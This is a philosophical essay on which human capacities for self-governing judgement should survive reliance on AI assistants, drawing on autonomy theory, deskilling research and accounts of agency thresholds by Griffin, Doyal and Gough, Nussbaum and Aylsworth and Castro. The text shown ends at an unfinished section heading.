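# Which human capacities for autonomous judgement AI assistance must preserve, and which losses are tolerable

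## Autonomy, capacities and what AI assistance takes over

Many people now use AI assistants, programs that answer questions, draft text and recommend actions in ordinary language, for mental work they used to do themselves. People who hand over a task for long enough may lose the ability to do it unaided. ChatGPT had 700 million users by mid-2025, and about 70% of its traffic was unrelated to work, according to a report by the US National Bureau of Economic Research and OpenAI that Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise in *Brainrot* (2026). Philosophers, psychologists and teachers disagree about how much the resulting losses matter. Some philosophers treat a few mental capacities as distinct from the rest because a person without them can no longer set, judge and pursue her own goals.

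Two invented cases show the range of capacities people can lose by relying on a tool. A man learned long division at school, has used a calculator for thirty years, and can no longer divide 7,392 by 28 on paper. He still knows when a problem calls for division, and he would notice if the calculator showed 26, because the answer must be above 200. A woman holds opinions about rent control, vaccines and whether her brother should leave his job. When a friend asks why, she asks a chatbot for the reasons and reads them out. Without it she can't give any reasons, and she doesn't know which facts would change her mind.

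Almost everybody holds sound beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten, and few people could explain how anyone knows the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The woman is different because she can neither rebuild the reasons for her opinions nor judge the reasons the chatbot gives her. Most people would worry about her loss but not about the man's. Is there a good reason for that difference, or is hers the same kind of loss on a larger scale? And which losses may a person accept in return for the assistant's help?

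### Autonomy and its two conditions

Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean governing one's life by one's own judgements and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sorts the requirements theorists have proposed into two families. The competence condition requires the mental abilities needed for self-government. The encyclopedia mentions rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception, and *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) also names memory, imagination, planning and emotional regulation. The authenticity condition requires that a person's values and motives be her own, not the product of manipulation or another distorting influence. A clear-headed cult recruit may meet only the competence condition, while someone with advancing dementia may keep her own values but lose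 the abilities she needs to act on them.

Theorists have argued most about authenticity. Harry Frankfurt, whose account of free will other writers applied to autonomy, holds that a desire is a person's own when she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Gerald Dworkin revised his own view so that a person need not identify with her desires but must be able to ask whether she does. John Christman makes a person's autonomy depend on how she came to be as she is.

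Christman's approach responds to a weakness in Frankfurt's. Manipulation can corrupt a person's approval of her desires as easily as the desires themselves, and if a further approval has to confirm the first, the checking never ends. Someone who has absorbed her values from a chatbot over several years may endorse them without reservation. She would pass Frankfurt's test, but Christman's would require asking how she acquired them.

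Other philosophers, such as Bernard Berofsky, don't require endorsement and equate autonomy with a set of competences, chiefly the capacity to respond to reasons. Even on their accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must be able to think critically and reflectively. Proponents of the different theories disagree about what makes a value one's own, but they more or less agree that an autonomous person can step back from what she wants or thinks and examine it. The woman with the chatbot seems to lack this ability.

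The encyclopedia distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, may ever reach. Any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. A definition is therefore too demanding if it excludes everyone who consults an assistant about a difficult choice.

Autonomy also varies from one part of life to another. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish global autonomy, a person's level of self-government across all her spheres of action, from domain-specific autonomy, her capacity for self-governed action within one area of skill or expertise. She can lose domain-specific autonomy in one area and keep it everywhere else. The encyclopedia's example is an addicted smoker who governs her life in general but, on some views, cannot govern her smoking. Buijsman and colleagues' example is a coder who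 comes to depend on an AI coding assistant. They think her loss may be unproblematic if she now produces better code with the assistant than she used to produce alone.

That condition assumes that the assistant will remain available and that the coder can still tell whether the code does what she wanted. The same authors say they believe that losing autonomy in decision-making or control over one's values is much more problematic than losing skill in coding or mental arithmetic. This ranking needs a criterion, and the obvious candidate is whether the person can still govern her life after the loss.

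### From one delegated task to a lost capacity

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. The psychologists Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), defined it more broadly, as any physical action that changes a task to make it less mentally demanding. This includes tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone, and the term does not imply that such actions do any damage.

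AI assistance may damage a skill or a capacity. A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task well, such as mental arithmetic or reading a scan. A capacity is a general power that many skills draw on, such as weighing reasons. Ferdman, whose work Chalkidis and Søgaard take up, holds that capacities are what should be protected, and lists epistemic (knowing), social (living with others), creative (making) and volitional (willing) capacities.

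Much writing about AI and the mind treats four different conditions as one. Suppose a lawyer who reads contracts for hidden risks has an AI assistant read one for her on a busy Friday. She has not used her ability on that occasion, but she has lost nothing. If she does the same with every contract for a year, she will be out of practice, and would be slow for a week or two if she went back to the work. After five years, she may miss clauses she once caught at a glance and need retraining to catch them again. She has then lost a skill, but not necessarily a capacity. To show that she had lost a capacity, we would need evidence that she also weighs reasons badly in other matters, such as when she chooses a school for her son or hears two colleagues' different accounts of a quarrel.

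These conditions shade into one another. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the loss of skill as a gradual process along a spectrum, in which a skill partly atrophies as its owner practises it less. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains that this process is hard for the person losing the skill to stop, because each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they wear the skill away. The lawyer can therefore become worse at her job without ever choosing to.

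The four conditions also require different evidence. Researchers can observe non-use by watching people skip a step because an assistant will do it. They need a test without the assistant to show that a skill has weakened, and tests across several unrelated kinds of task to show anything about a capacity. Most experiments on skill loss under AI assistance provide only the first or second kind of evidence.

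Medical education has two standard terms for the loss of skill. Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task, and never-skilling means failing to acquire it because a machine did the task from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns faulty practices from an AI system's errors. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, tie these risks to the kind of task a learner hands over. Handing over rote work frees the learner's attention for harder problems, but handing over clinical reasoning exposes her to all three risks.

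Deskilling is easier to detect and treat than the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. The person once did well, so a later test reveals the decline, and *AI as Teammate* notes that the remedy, in principle, is to bring back the practice that the machine displaced. A student who never acquired the skill has no earlier score for comparison and no memory of working without help. This risk continues after training. An experienced doctor may never learn to recognise a condition she has hardly ever seen if she lets a system do the reasoning when she meets it.

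*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, sets out a pessimistic argument that losing skills can undermine a capacity. Teachers who welcome AI propose to let it do the routine work while students learn judgement. The pessimist replies that a student cannot judge an integral she could never have computed, or criticise a proof she could not have constructed, because judgement grows out of the routine work. If that is right, never learning to do enough particular tasks (never-skilling) would leave the general capacity for judgement without a basis. The argument is strongest for judgement within a field. It is much weaker for weighing reasons in general, which people also practise in conversation, in families and in disputes with their neighbours, so a person who cannot integrate may still judge character very well.

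### What is new about an assistant that gives reasons

The worry that a tool will weaken the capacity it assists goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*. In it, the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention of writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop exercising their memory, that Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), and that readers will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a written text can only repeat the same words when questioned. His complaint does not apply to a chatbot, which will answer, elaborate and concede points for as long as anyone keeps asking. But this makes Thamus's complaint harder to dismiss, because readers who once had to work out for themselves what a text meant can now ask the chatbot.

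Calculators revived the fear, but the collapse mostly did not happen. Schools rebuilt the teaching of arithmetic around number sense, a feel for quantities and for whether an answer is plausible, which the man in the first case has kept. *Ascertaining Learning* traces this outcome to two features of the calculator. Its scope was limited, so pupils still had to decide what to calculate and what to make of the answer. Users also knew what they could trust it with. Generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, lacks both features. It gives plausible output at every level of a problem, from the sum to the interpretation, so a person no longer has to do any part of the work because the tool can't. The comparison with calculators is therefore not reassuring, though it does not prove that harm will follow this time.

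A person who uses a route planner still chooses the destination, knows why she is going, and can see when she has arrived. But if she asks an assistant whether to move to another city, it can propose the considerations, weigh them, answer her objections and recommend a decision. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, calls this epistemic labour, and locates the danger in unstructured delegation, where AI systems take over evaluation and people adopt no new role in return. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, make the same distinction in psychology. They use "offloading" for strategically handing over a discrete task, as with a calculator, and "cognitive surrender" for giving up critical evaluation and adopting the machine's judgement as one's own.

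People ask AI for help with ends as well as means. In a 2025 survey that Chalkidis and Søgaard report, organising one's life and finding purpose ranked second and third among the uses of generative AI, behind therapy and companionship. The survey drew mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, so the ranking may reflect who posts there more than it reflects users in general.

Opinions raise a further difficulty, because a belief differs from a stored fact such as a telephone number. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe believing something as taking a stance for which one is answerable. By their definition, a person offloads a belief when she adopts it at least partly because of what the system produced, then reasons from it or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it after the conversation ends. She can meet all three conditions and still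 feel that she made up her own mind.

This describes part of the woman's situation, but the definition is very broad. One of the paper's own examples is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, shops at the expensive supermarket it suggests, and gradually comes to see himself as the sort of person who shops there. He may be perfectly able to reconsider. The three conditions concern where a belief came from and what effects it has afterwards, so a person can meet them and still be able to examine the belief.

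Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people have outsourced their thinking to one another for countless generations, which is a reason to doubt that any of this is new. Priests, lawyers, newspapers and relatives have all supplied ready-made conclusions and arguments for them. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a human informant passes on a belief already held elsewhere, whereas an AI system generates or frames one that the user would not have reached alone. But a good advocate does that too. Two other differences are more convincing. Human advisers are mostly limited to a few subjects and a few hours of the day, and they disagree with each other, so the listener has to choose between them. An assistant covers every subject at any hour, and because millions of people consult the same few systems, a change to one can shift many users' opinions in the same direction.

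The other difference is that an AI system seldom shows its user when it is failing. Buijsman and colleagues compare AI systems with an MRI scanner, whose operators learn its known failures, so they can see that a patient has not held his breath and pause the scan. An AI system may attach high confidence to an answer that is wildly wrong, so its user cannot tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think. Buijsman and colleagues count this as damage to metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, and so to the competence condition. It can happen on the first day of use, before she has lost any skill, and taking the system away may be enough to restore her competence. If the system has also shifted her values without her noticing, they expect the repair to be much harder, because she would have to judge the change by values it has already altered.

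## The distinction between losing agency and losing quality of life

Rational agency consists of the powers to set one's own ends, judge them by reasons, revise them and act on them. A capacity is required if a person without it is no longer an autonomous rational agent, or falls below the minimum for being one. A quality-of-life loss makes her life worse but leaves her with all four powers, so she can still govern it.

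The distinction depends on what a person can still do after the loss, not on how much she suffers from it. A concert pianist whose hands stop working may lose her profession, her income and the activity she loved most. This is a terrible loss of quality of life, but she keeps her agency because she can still decide how to live. A man who has slowly become unable to notice reasons for changing his mind may feel no worse, but if he can no longer revise any of his ends, he has lost part of his agency.

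### Three accounts of the minimum

The distinction comes from philosophers writing about human rights, welfare and justice, not AI. They wanted to state what every person is owed without claiming that everyone is owed a good life, and they set that minimum at different levels.

James Griffin argued in *On Human Rights* (2008) that human rights protect "our capacity to choose and to pursue our conception of a worthwhile life". He called this capacity normative agency. It requires that a person choose her own path without being controlled by "someone or something else", that she have enough education, information and resources to make the choice real, and that nobody forcibly stop her from pursuing that path. In a passage quoted in Tasioulas's *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), Griffin adds that rights protect only "the more austere life of a normative agent", not a fully flourishing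 life.

Griffin gives the example of a bad marriage in which one partner treats the other coldly for years, causing suffering that adds up to something much worse than a short period of torture. He holds that the cruel partner violates the other's human rights only once the treatment begins to undermine the other's ability to function as an agent. A person's quality of life can therefore fall very far before her agency is affected.

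Joseph Raz and Allen Buchanan accuse Griffin of giving two different answers to how much an agent must be able to do. Sometimes he seems to require only the bare capacity to act intentionally, which even a slave has. Elsewhere he requires a range of valuable options and the means to pursue them. Tasioulas suggests a more charitable reading, in which the bare capacity qualifies someone for human rights, and those rights protect both the capacity and its reasonably effective exercise.

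The ambiguity matters for AI assistance because someone who does whatever a chatbot recommends still acts intentionally. If acting intentionally were enough for agency, hardly any user could lose it. If agency required a wide range of valuable options, many misfortunes would count as losses of agency, including poverty and living in a remote village. The useful measure is between these two, and is the ability to judge one's purposes as well as act on them. Griffin also thought that a protected line has to be simple, and that it should leave "a generous safety margin" because people tend to make exceptions. By the same reasoning, people might protect somewhat more judgement than agency strictly requires.

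In *A theory of human need*, Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) hold that all human beings have objective needs for health and autonomy. Gough explains in *Lists and thresholds* that something is a need, rather than a want, if people suffer serious harm without it. He and Doyal define serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good". Anxiety and unhappiness are not serious harm in this sense, though they may accompany it.

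Autonomy at its most basic is, on their account, the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. A person must be able to form aims, form beliefs about how to achieve them, and check those beliefs against evidence. Gough lists six marks of someone who has at least this much autonomy:

- she can form the aims and beliefs common to her way of life;
- she has enough confidence to want to act and take part in social life;
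- she sometimes does act, by forming consistent aims and beliefs and discussing them with others;
- she perceives her actions as her own and not someone else's;
- she understands what limits her chances of success;
- she can take responsibility for what she does.

Doyal and Gough had mental illness in mind, and they use the list to identify the disablement that results when one or more of the marks is missing. They also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, which is the capacity to compare cultural rules, reflect on those of one's own culture, and work with others to change them. The woman who reads out a chatbot's reasons for her opinions on rent control has most of the six marks, since she has aims, acts on them and answers for what she does. But she struggles to check beliefs against evidence and to reflect in the way critical autonomy demands.

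Whether she has suffered serious harm therefore depends partly on which level sets the minimum. Des Gasper has criticised Doyal and Gough for justifying basic needs by the harm people suffer without them, then relying on that justification to support critical autonomy, a much more ambitious goal. Gough largely accepts the criticism. Doyal and Gough even used the best-performing country of the time, Sweden in the late 1980s, as a practical measure of the higher level. Anyone who claims that AI assistance must preserve critical autonomy likewise needs a further argument, because many people who seldom question the rules of their culture still run their own lives.

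Starting from human dignity, Martha Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a society is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen ten central capabilities "at some appropriate threshold level". A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could eat. Similarly, someone who lets an assistant plan her weekend, but could have planned it herself, has not lost the capability.

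In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, the abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also include the outside conditions for using them. Her threshold is a level of combined capability. She observes that people usually acquire an internal capability by exercising it, and may lose it if they have no opportunity to do so. AI assistance leaves that opportunity open, but a person who never takes it may lose the capability too.

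Nussbaum allows a surrogate to exercise some opportunities for a person with a cognitive disability, and even to supply part of the internal capability, for instance by voting on her behalf. But she proposes this for people who cannot develop enough capacity for choice on their own. Her proposal gives no reason to let people who have that capacity lose it, even if a machine could maintain their combined capability by supplying the lost ability.

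Nussbaum's minimum is also broader than the other two. Her list includes play and living in relation to animals and nature, so someone could fall below her threshold and still be fully able to govern their own life. Gough finds it "incredible" that a relationship with nature should rank alongside practical reason, the power to think about how to live. Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation (living with and for others) a special role because they organise all the other capabilities. The full list describes a life with dignity, and only part of it concerns agency.

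Nussbaum also holds that a society cannot make up for too little of one capability by providing more of another. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build this idea into a formal model of AI assistance, in which each person has a claim to function above a threshold in several distinct areas of life. On this view, an assistant that doubled a person's output at work would not make up for leaving them unable to decide what to work for. Ratti and Graves (2025), who apply Nussbaum's approach to medical AI in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, remark that she leaves unclear where the threshold lies.

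### Tasioulas's objection

Tasioulas argues that a minimum based on agency alone covers too little. Griffin gives human rights only to those who actually have the capacity for normative agency, which excludes newborn babies and people with profound mental disabilities. Griffin also has to explain the right not to be tortured in terms of the damage pain does to a victim's ability to decide and stick to her decision. Tasioulas finds this needlessly roundabout, since the pain itself is already a good reason for the right. He thinks rights to education, work and leisure likewise rest largely on people's interests in knowledge, accomplishment and play.

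Tasioulas also argues that when Griffin does support a richer set of rights, he relies on the well-being he meant to leave out. For example, Griffin's defence of a right to same-sex marriage relies heavily on the value of deep personal relations and accomplishment. *Personhood versus Human Needs as Grounds for Human Rights* makes a related criticism from the standpoint of human needs, arguing that Griffin's understanding of agency is narrowly liberal. On such an understanding, a woman who lets her family guide her largest decisions might seem less of an agent than she is.

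The objection that agency covers too little is strong against a theory that bases human rights on agency, but weaker against a distinction between losing agency and losing quality of life. Someone who uses the distinction can agree that play, knowledge and freedom from pain matter greatly, class their loss as a loss of quality of life, and still hold that nobody should have to bear some of these losses. Tasioulas separates the question of which goods count from the question of when a good is important enough to give other people duties, and he accuses Griffin of conflating the two questions. On Tasioulas's view, a school may therefore have a duty to protect an ability that agency does not require.

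The charge about well-being is more troubling, because if describing agency required first saying what makes a life good, the two categories would overlap. A partial answer is that a person needs some idea of what is worth pursuing to judge her ends, but she does not need to have the things themselves. A hermit can understand the value of friendship and choose to live without it. The answer works less well for someone who has never had a close friend or finished anything difficult, since she may not know what she is giving up. At least for people still growing up, some goods may be part of how agency develops.

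### Three criteria for AI assistance

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) needed a definition of disempowerment that they could apply to transcripts of conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. On their account, losing a skill disempowers her only if the skill is integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what matters to her or acting on her values. Their example of a harmless loss is giving up the ability to navigate by the stars for GPS.

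This definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, as they point out. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misstates her position. Under this definition she is disempowered, even though she could have written an accurate comment herself. The definition has more trouble with an assistant that is always right about the facts and always guesses correctly what its user cares about. That user might hold true beliefs and act in line with her values without exercising any judgement, and if only outcomes counted, she would have lost nothing.

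Sharma and colleagues partly avoid this conclusion. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning assistant risks disempowering a user if it substitutes its own value judgements for hers. They do not protect her judgement about facts to a comparable degree. To turn their criterion into a test for required capacities, one has to ask whether the person could still perceive, value and act for herself, as well as whether things turned out well.

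*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, defines fundamental skills as those that build individual or collective autonomy. It includes three kinds: general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, abilities that communities need for democratic decision-making, and abilities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition and value-based decision-making. On this view, there is nothing wrong with using a pocket calculator, but it is wrong to rely on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay.

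Buijsman and colleagues rank control over one's values above coding and mental arithmetic, though this is more a comparison than a full criterion for which losses are tolerable. They reason that depending on technology for one task often increases a person's overall autonomy in pursuing higher-level goals. Someone who no longer does sums in her head can spend the time running her business. If she loses control over her values, she has no secure higher-level goals for the technology to serve.

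### The criteria applied to five cases

The table applies the three criteria to the lasting loss of five abilities. Some verdicts come from examples in the sources, and the others follow from the sources' definitions.

| Ability lost | Sharma and colleagues | *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* | Buijsman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celestial navigation | Not disempowering | Not fundamental | Acceptable if the sailor now navigates better |
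| Mental arithmetic | Not disempowering if she still notices implausible results | Not fundamental | Much less serious than losing control over values |
| Drafting prose | Disempowering if she can no longer tell whether a text expresses her view | Fundamental, at least for someone learning to write essays | Acceptable if she writes better with help and can judge the result |
| Choosing a partner | Disempowering if the choice no longer reflects her values | Fundamental | Serious |
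| Judging a moral question | Disempowering if the verdict is no longer authentically hers | Fundamental | Serious |

Celestial navigation is dispensable under all three criteria. A sailor whose GPS fails may be in danger, but he knows that he is lost and can decide what to do. The abstract does list "the case of an electromagnetic pulse" among its arguments, presumably because such a pulse would disable the machines people depend on. Taken alone, that argument would support keeping celestial navigation at least as strongly as keeping moral judgement. It is a reason to keep a backup, which can be worth having whether or not agency depends on it.

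The verdicts on mental arithmetic agree only if the loss is narrow. The man who can no longer do long division still knows when to divide and roughly how large the answer should be. If he lost that knowledge too, he could not tell whether a loan would cost him a tenth of his income or half of it. He would misjudge his own situation, which Sharma and colleagues count as disempowering, and he would lack one of the general capacities for informed decisions that the abstract calls fundamental.

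The criteria differ most on drafting prose. For Buijsman and colleagues, writing with a language model resembles coding with one, so it mainly matters whether the person and the model together do better than the person alone. The abstract's example is a beginner's essay, where the quality of the finished text matters less, because writing it is how the student learns to construct an argument. Sharma and colleagues would ask what the text is for, since a letter to an estranged sister should express the writer's values and a letter to the gas company need not. They found users who regretted sending messages an assistant had drafted, one of whom wrote "it wasn't me". At least on that occasion, such users lacked one of Gough's marks of minimal autonomy, the perception of one's actions as one's own.

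These differences suggest that "drafting prose" is too broad a description to settle whether its loss is tolerable. A person can lose the skill of composing fluent sentences and still govern her life. The ability to work out what she thinks, and to recognise when a text misrepresents it, is much closer to a required capacity. A student may need to practise composing sentences to develop that ability, while an experienced writer may be able to give up composing them.

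The abstract is the strictest of the three about choosing a partner, because it aims to identify choices for which people should not consult a language model. That rule would cover even a single consultation, which need not weaken any capacity. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as a problem in itself, and would object only if the advice distorted the person's beliefs or led her to act against her values. Buijsman and colleagues would look at whether she keeps control of the decision. A woman who asks an assistant to compare two suitors, then rejects its recommendation because she knows she would be bored, has lost no agency.

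Losing the ability to judge moral questions is serious on every criterion, but for different reasons. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a user whether to report a colleague's fraud, and she accepts the answer without seeing why fraud matters. Sharma and colleagues could object that the value judgement is not authentically hers, while Buijsman and colleagues could object that she has given up control over her values. The abstract adds a different kind of reason, that no AI system can simulate moral cognition.

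### Why "what AI cannot simulate" is an unstable criterion

Simulating moral cognition might mean producing its outward results, such as verdicts, arguments and answers to objections. If so, moral judgement would stop counting as a fundamental skill once an AI system could produce those results, even though nothing had changed in the people who might lose it. A criterion for which capacities humans must keep should not depend on what current AI systems can do.

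Alternatively, the claim might be that an AI system does not really understand moral reasons, however good its answers are. This would make the criterion more stable, but the criterion would no longer pick out the right abilities. One could equally say that a calculator does not understand numbers, which would make arithmetic a fundamental ability, yet the abstract gives the pocket calculator as an example of harmless automation.

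On either reading, the criterion depends on a fact about machines, which cannot show what a person needs in order to govern her life. Even if no machine could ever tell by taste that a soup needs salt, tasting soup would not be necessary for self-government. People would still need to judge their own ends if a machine judged moral questions superbly, but they would be more likely to stop doing so, because a convincing substitute is easier to rely on than a poor one.

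The criterion may reflect a sound worry that if an AI system only imitates moral judgement, a person who relies on it may get bad advice. That is a reason to distrust the advice, but a better system would weaken that reason. The abstract's first category, general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, gives a firmer basis for protecting moral judgement. A person who cannot ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, or how pursuing it would affect others, lacks part of those capacities whatever machines can do.

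Of the three criteria, Sharma and colleagues' comes closest to identifying the capacities that AI assistance must preserve, provided it is applied to what a person can do and not only to how her decisions turn out. The contrast between coding and values supports the same conclusion but does not settle the cases in between.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

A person falls below the minimum when she can no longer set, judge, revise or act on her ends to the degree that self-government requires. The woman with the chatbot would fall below it if she could not assess the chatbot's reasons on any important subject, including whether to keep relying on it. If she had this difficulty only with rent control and vaccines, and still judged her friendships and work for herself, she would have lost some autonomy on those two subjects but would still be an autonomous person.

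Decline above the minimum weakens a required capacity but leaves the person with enough of it. Someone who used to see four objections to a plan, and now sees one, can still reject the plan. But she is easier to mislead than she was, and further decline could take her below the minimum. Griffin's safety margin would help guard against that. If minimal autonomy is the standard, losing some of what Doyal and Gough call critical autonomy also counts as decline above the minimum.

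Other losses reduce quality of life but leave agency intact. A novelist who can no longer write her own sentences may miss the work every day and feel that her books no longer belong to her, but she can still decide whether to keep publishing them, learn to write again or do something else. Whether a loss affects agency does not determine how bad it is, so hers may be worse than a slight decline in someone else's reasoning.

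A loss can also harm other people while leaving the person's own agency intact. A doctor who can no longer spot a diagnostic system's mistakes may govern her own life as well as ever while her patients suffer. The abstract's category of democratic skills raises the same problem on a larger scale, since most citizens might manage their private lives well in a town where hardly anyone could follow an argument at a public meeting. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars deprives a weekend sailor of a pleasure, but it may lead a ship's officer to endanger everyone on board if the satellite signal fails.

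## Why the capacities for agency might come first

Even if losing agency differs from losing quality of life, a philosopher who wants to put agency first still has to explain why it deserves more protection. In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) try to do this with an argument drawn from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy.

They ask only whether an undergraduate may let a chatbot write her assigned humanities paper, in which she must give or assess reasons for a disputed conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong. They answer that she has a moral duty to write it herself, because doing so develops her capacity to govern her own life.

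### Aylsworth and Castro's argument

They first argue that not every lost ability is a moral concern. People who grew up with word processors may not know how to change a typewriter ribbon, and hardly anyone now churns butter by hand, but few people would call either a moral problem. Even a valuable ability can be worth giving up. The people who passed on the 12,000 lines of Homer's *Odyssey* from memory may well have remembered more than people do today, but writing preserves far more knowledge. Anyone who objects to losing an ability therefore has to show that it is worth more than what people gain in exchange.

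Several familiar objections to chatbots fail this test. If letting a chatbot write a paper is cheating, a teacher can permit it by changing the rules. Employers who expect graduates to write unaided may stop expecting it. London cab drivers spend years memorising 25,000 streets for a licensing exam, while Uber drivers navigate by phone GPS. Aylsworth and Castro also reject the warning that a person may one day be without her tools.

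Aylsworth and Castro find more promise in the teachers' slogan that writing is thinking, but they consider it incomplete. A student can ask why she should think hard about difficult material, and if the answer is that it will help her find a job, she can ask why that matters. The questions have to end in something valuable for its own sake, which has what philosophers call final value. Neither difficulty nor enjoyment is enough to give an activity final value. Counting the blades of grass in a garden would be extremely difficult, and somebody might love doing it, but they expect most readers to agree with the philosopher John Rawls that it would be pointless.

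The final value they propose is what Kant called humanity, a rational agent's capacity to set and pursue her own ends. They use "humanity" and "autonomy" interchangeably. To show that nobody can consistently dismiss this capacity, they imagine asking someone why humanity has no value. She would presumably give reasons, using her capacity to evaluate ends, and they hold that by using it she would endorse it. They take this argument from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, and admit that it does not work against a nihilist who rejects humanity for no reason and never reflects on anything, though such a person would not ask why she should write her own essays.

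Aylsworth and Castro credit humanity with three features that other goods lack:

- Its value is objective, so it makes a claim on every rational agent. A person may or may not care about understanding *Othello*, but she cannot help caring about her capacity to decide what to care about.
- Its value is unconditional. Nobody forfeits it by behaving badly.
- Its value is non-fungible, meaning that nothing of equal worth can replace it. A murderer cannot make up for a killing by bringing another person into the world.

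They add that humanity is "lexically prior" to pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, so no amount of either could justify giving it up.

Aylsworth and Castro derive a duty from the value of humanity using Kant's formula of humanity, which says that one must always treat humanity, in oneself and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Under this principle, people must respect humanity but need not produce as much of it as they can, so they have no duty to have more children. Respecting one's own humanity does require maintaining the abilities it depends on. Because a duty to maintain every talent would be absurd, Aylsworth and Castro limit it to the abilities a person uses to step back from her desires, decide which of them matter, and revise her idea of a good life. She may still let a machine correct her spelling, plan her route to work and keep track of her appointments.

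The duty is also what Kant called imperfect, which means that it leaves room to choose when and how to fulfil it. That room has limits. Aylsworth and Castro borrow an example from David Velleman, of a man who swims two mornings a week to stay fit and one morning doesn't feel like going. If not feeling like it were a good enough reason to stay at home, he would never have committed himself to swimming at all. The whole argument then runs as follows:

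1. A person ought to cultivate her humanity, because it has final value.
2. Anyone with such a duty who meets a good and unique chance to fulfil it should take that chance, unless she has a good reason to pass it up.
3. Writing one's own humanities papers is a chance of this kind.
4. A student should therefore write her own.

The third step rests on what a student does when she writes such a paper. Suppose her teacher assigns Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. She could have a chatbot write a response that passes, but she would miss the chance to ask whether she should change how she eats and to get an expert's comments on her reasoning. Someone who turns down a chess lesson also misses a chance to improve, but chess does not train the ability to tell which ends are worth having, as writing the paper does.

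Aylsworth and Castro limit the conclusion to well-designed assignments that a teacher reads and comments on. They see nothing wrong with using ChatGPT to summarise a conference trip for an expenses claim. They also accept that AI can make people more capable, as it has made chess players like Magnus Carlsen more accurate. But Carlsen mastered chess before he studied with machines, and a beginner who let a machine play for her would have no mastery to build on.

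### Does using a capacity commit a person to valuing it?

The argument depends most on the claim that people endorse their capacity to evaluate ends whenever they use it. Korsgaard and others make arguments of this form, which try to derive what people ought to value from what every agent must be committed to. In a well-known 2006 objection, David Enoch imagines someone who asks why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without those commitments. Learning that agents must value agency would not tell this person why he should care.

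A Kantian can reply that nobody has this choice, since anyone who asks for a reason is already acting as an agent. Enoch answers that being unable to stop an activity is not a reason to value it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day has to aim at checkmate to play at all, but he need not think winning matters.

Aylsworth and Castro's version has a further weakness, because a person can use something without thinking it valuable for its own sake. A woman who takes the bus to a meeting where she argues for closing the bus service may have to admit that the bus is useful, but she needn't admit more. Similarly, someone who gives reasons against the value of humanity shows that she finds reasoning useful for winning an argument, but Aylsworth and Castro need the stronger conclusion that reasoning is valuable for its own sake. They quote the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who concedes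 that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate value and can only show people that they already accept it. Their argument therefore works better as an appeal to what reflective people believe than as a proof.

Endorsing a capacity today also does not commit anyone to keeping it. A man of seventy might, after careful thought, decide to let his daughter and an assistant make all his decisions from now on. He uses his judgement to decide this, and he does not contradict himself by concluding that he will need it less. Aylsworth and Castro can reply, following Paul Schofield, that a person may wrong her future self and cannot now consent on that self's behalf. This gives the man a reason to hesitate, but it cannot be a reason against every lasting choice, since people bind their future selves whenever they marry, emigrate or have children.

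These objections still leave a more modest conclusion, which holds even if Enoch is right. There is a reason to protect the capacity to judge ends first, because people use it to correct mistakes about every other loss. To call a loss tolerable is to judge that something else is worth it, and a person needs to be able to weigh reasons about her ends to make that judgement, check it later and take it back. The man who gave up long division can reconsider and relearn it if giving it up turns out to be a mistake. But if the woman who reads out a chatbot's reasons lost the ability to assess reasons altogether, she could not tell whether she had made a mistake.

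### Does non-fungible value rule out every trade?

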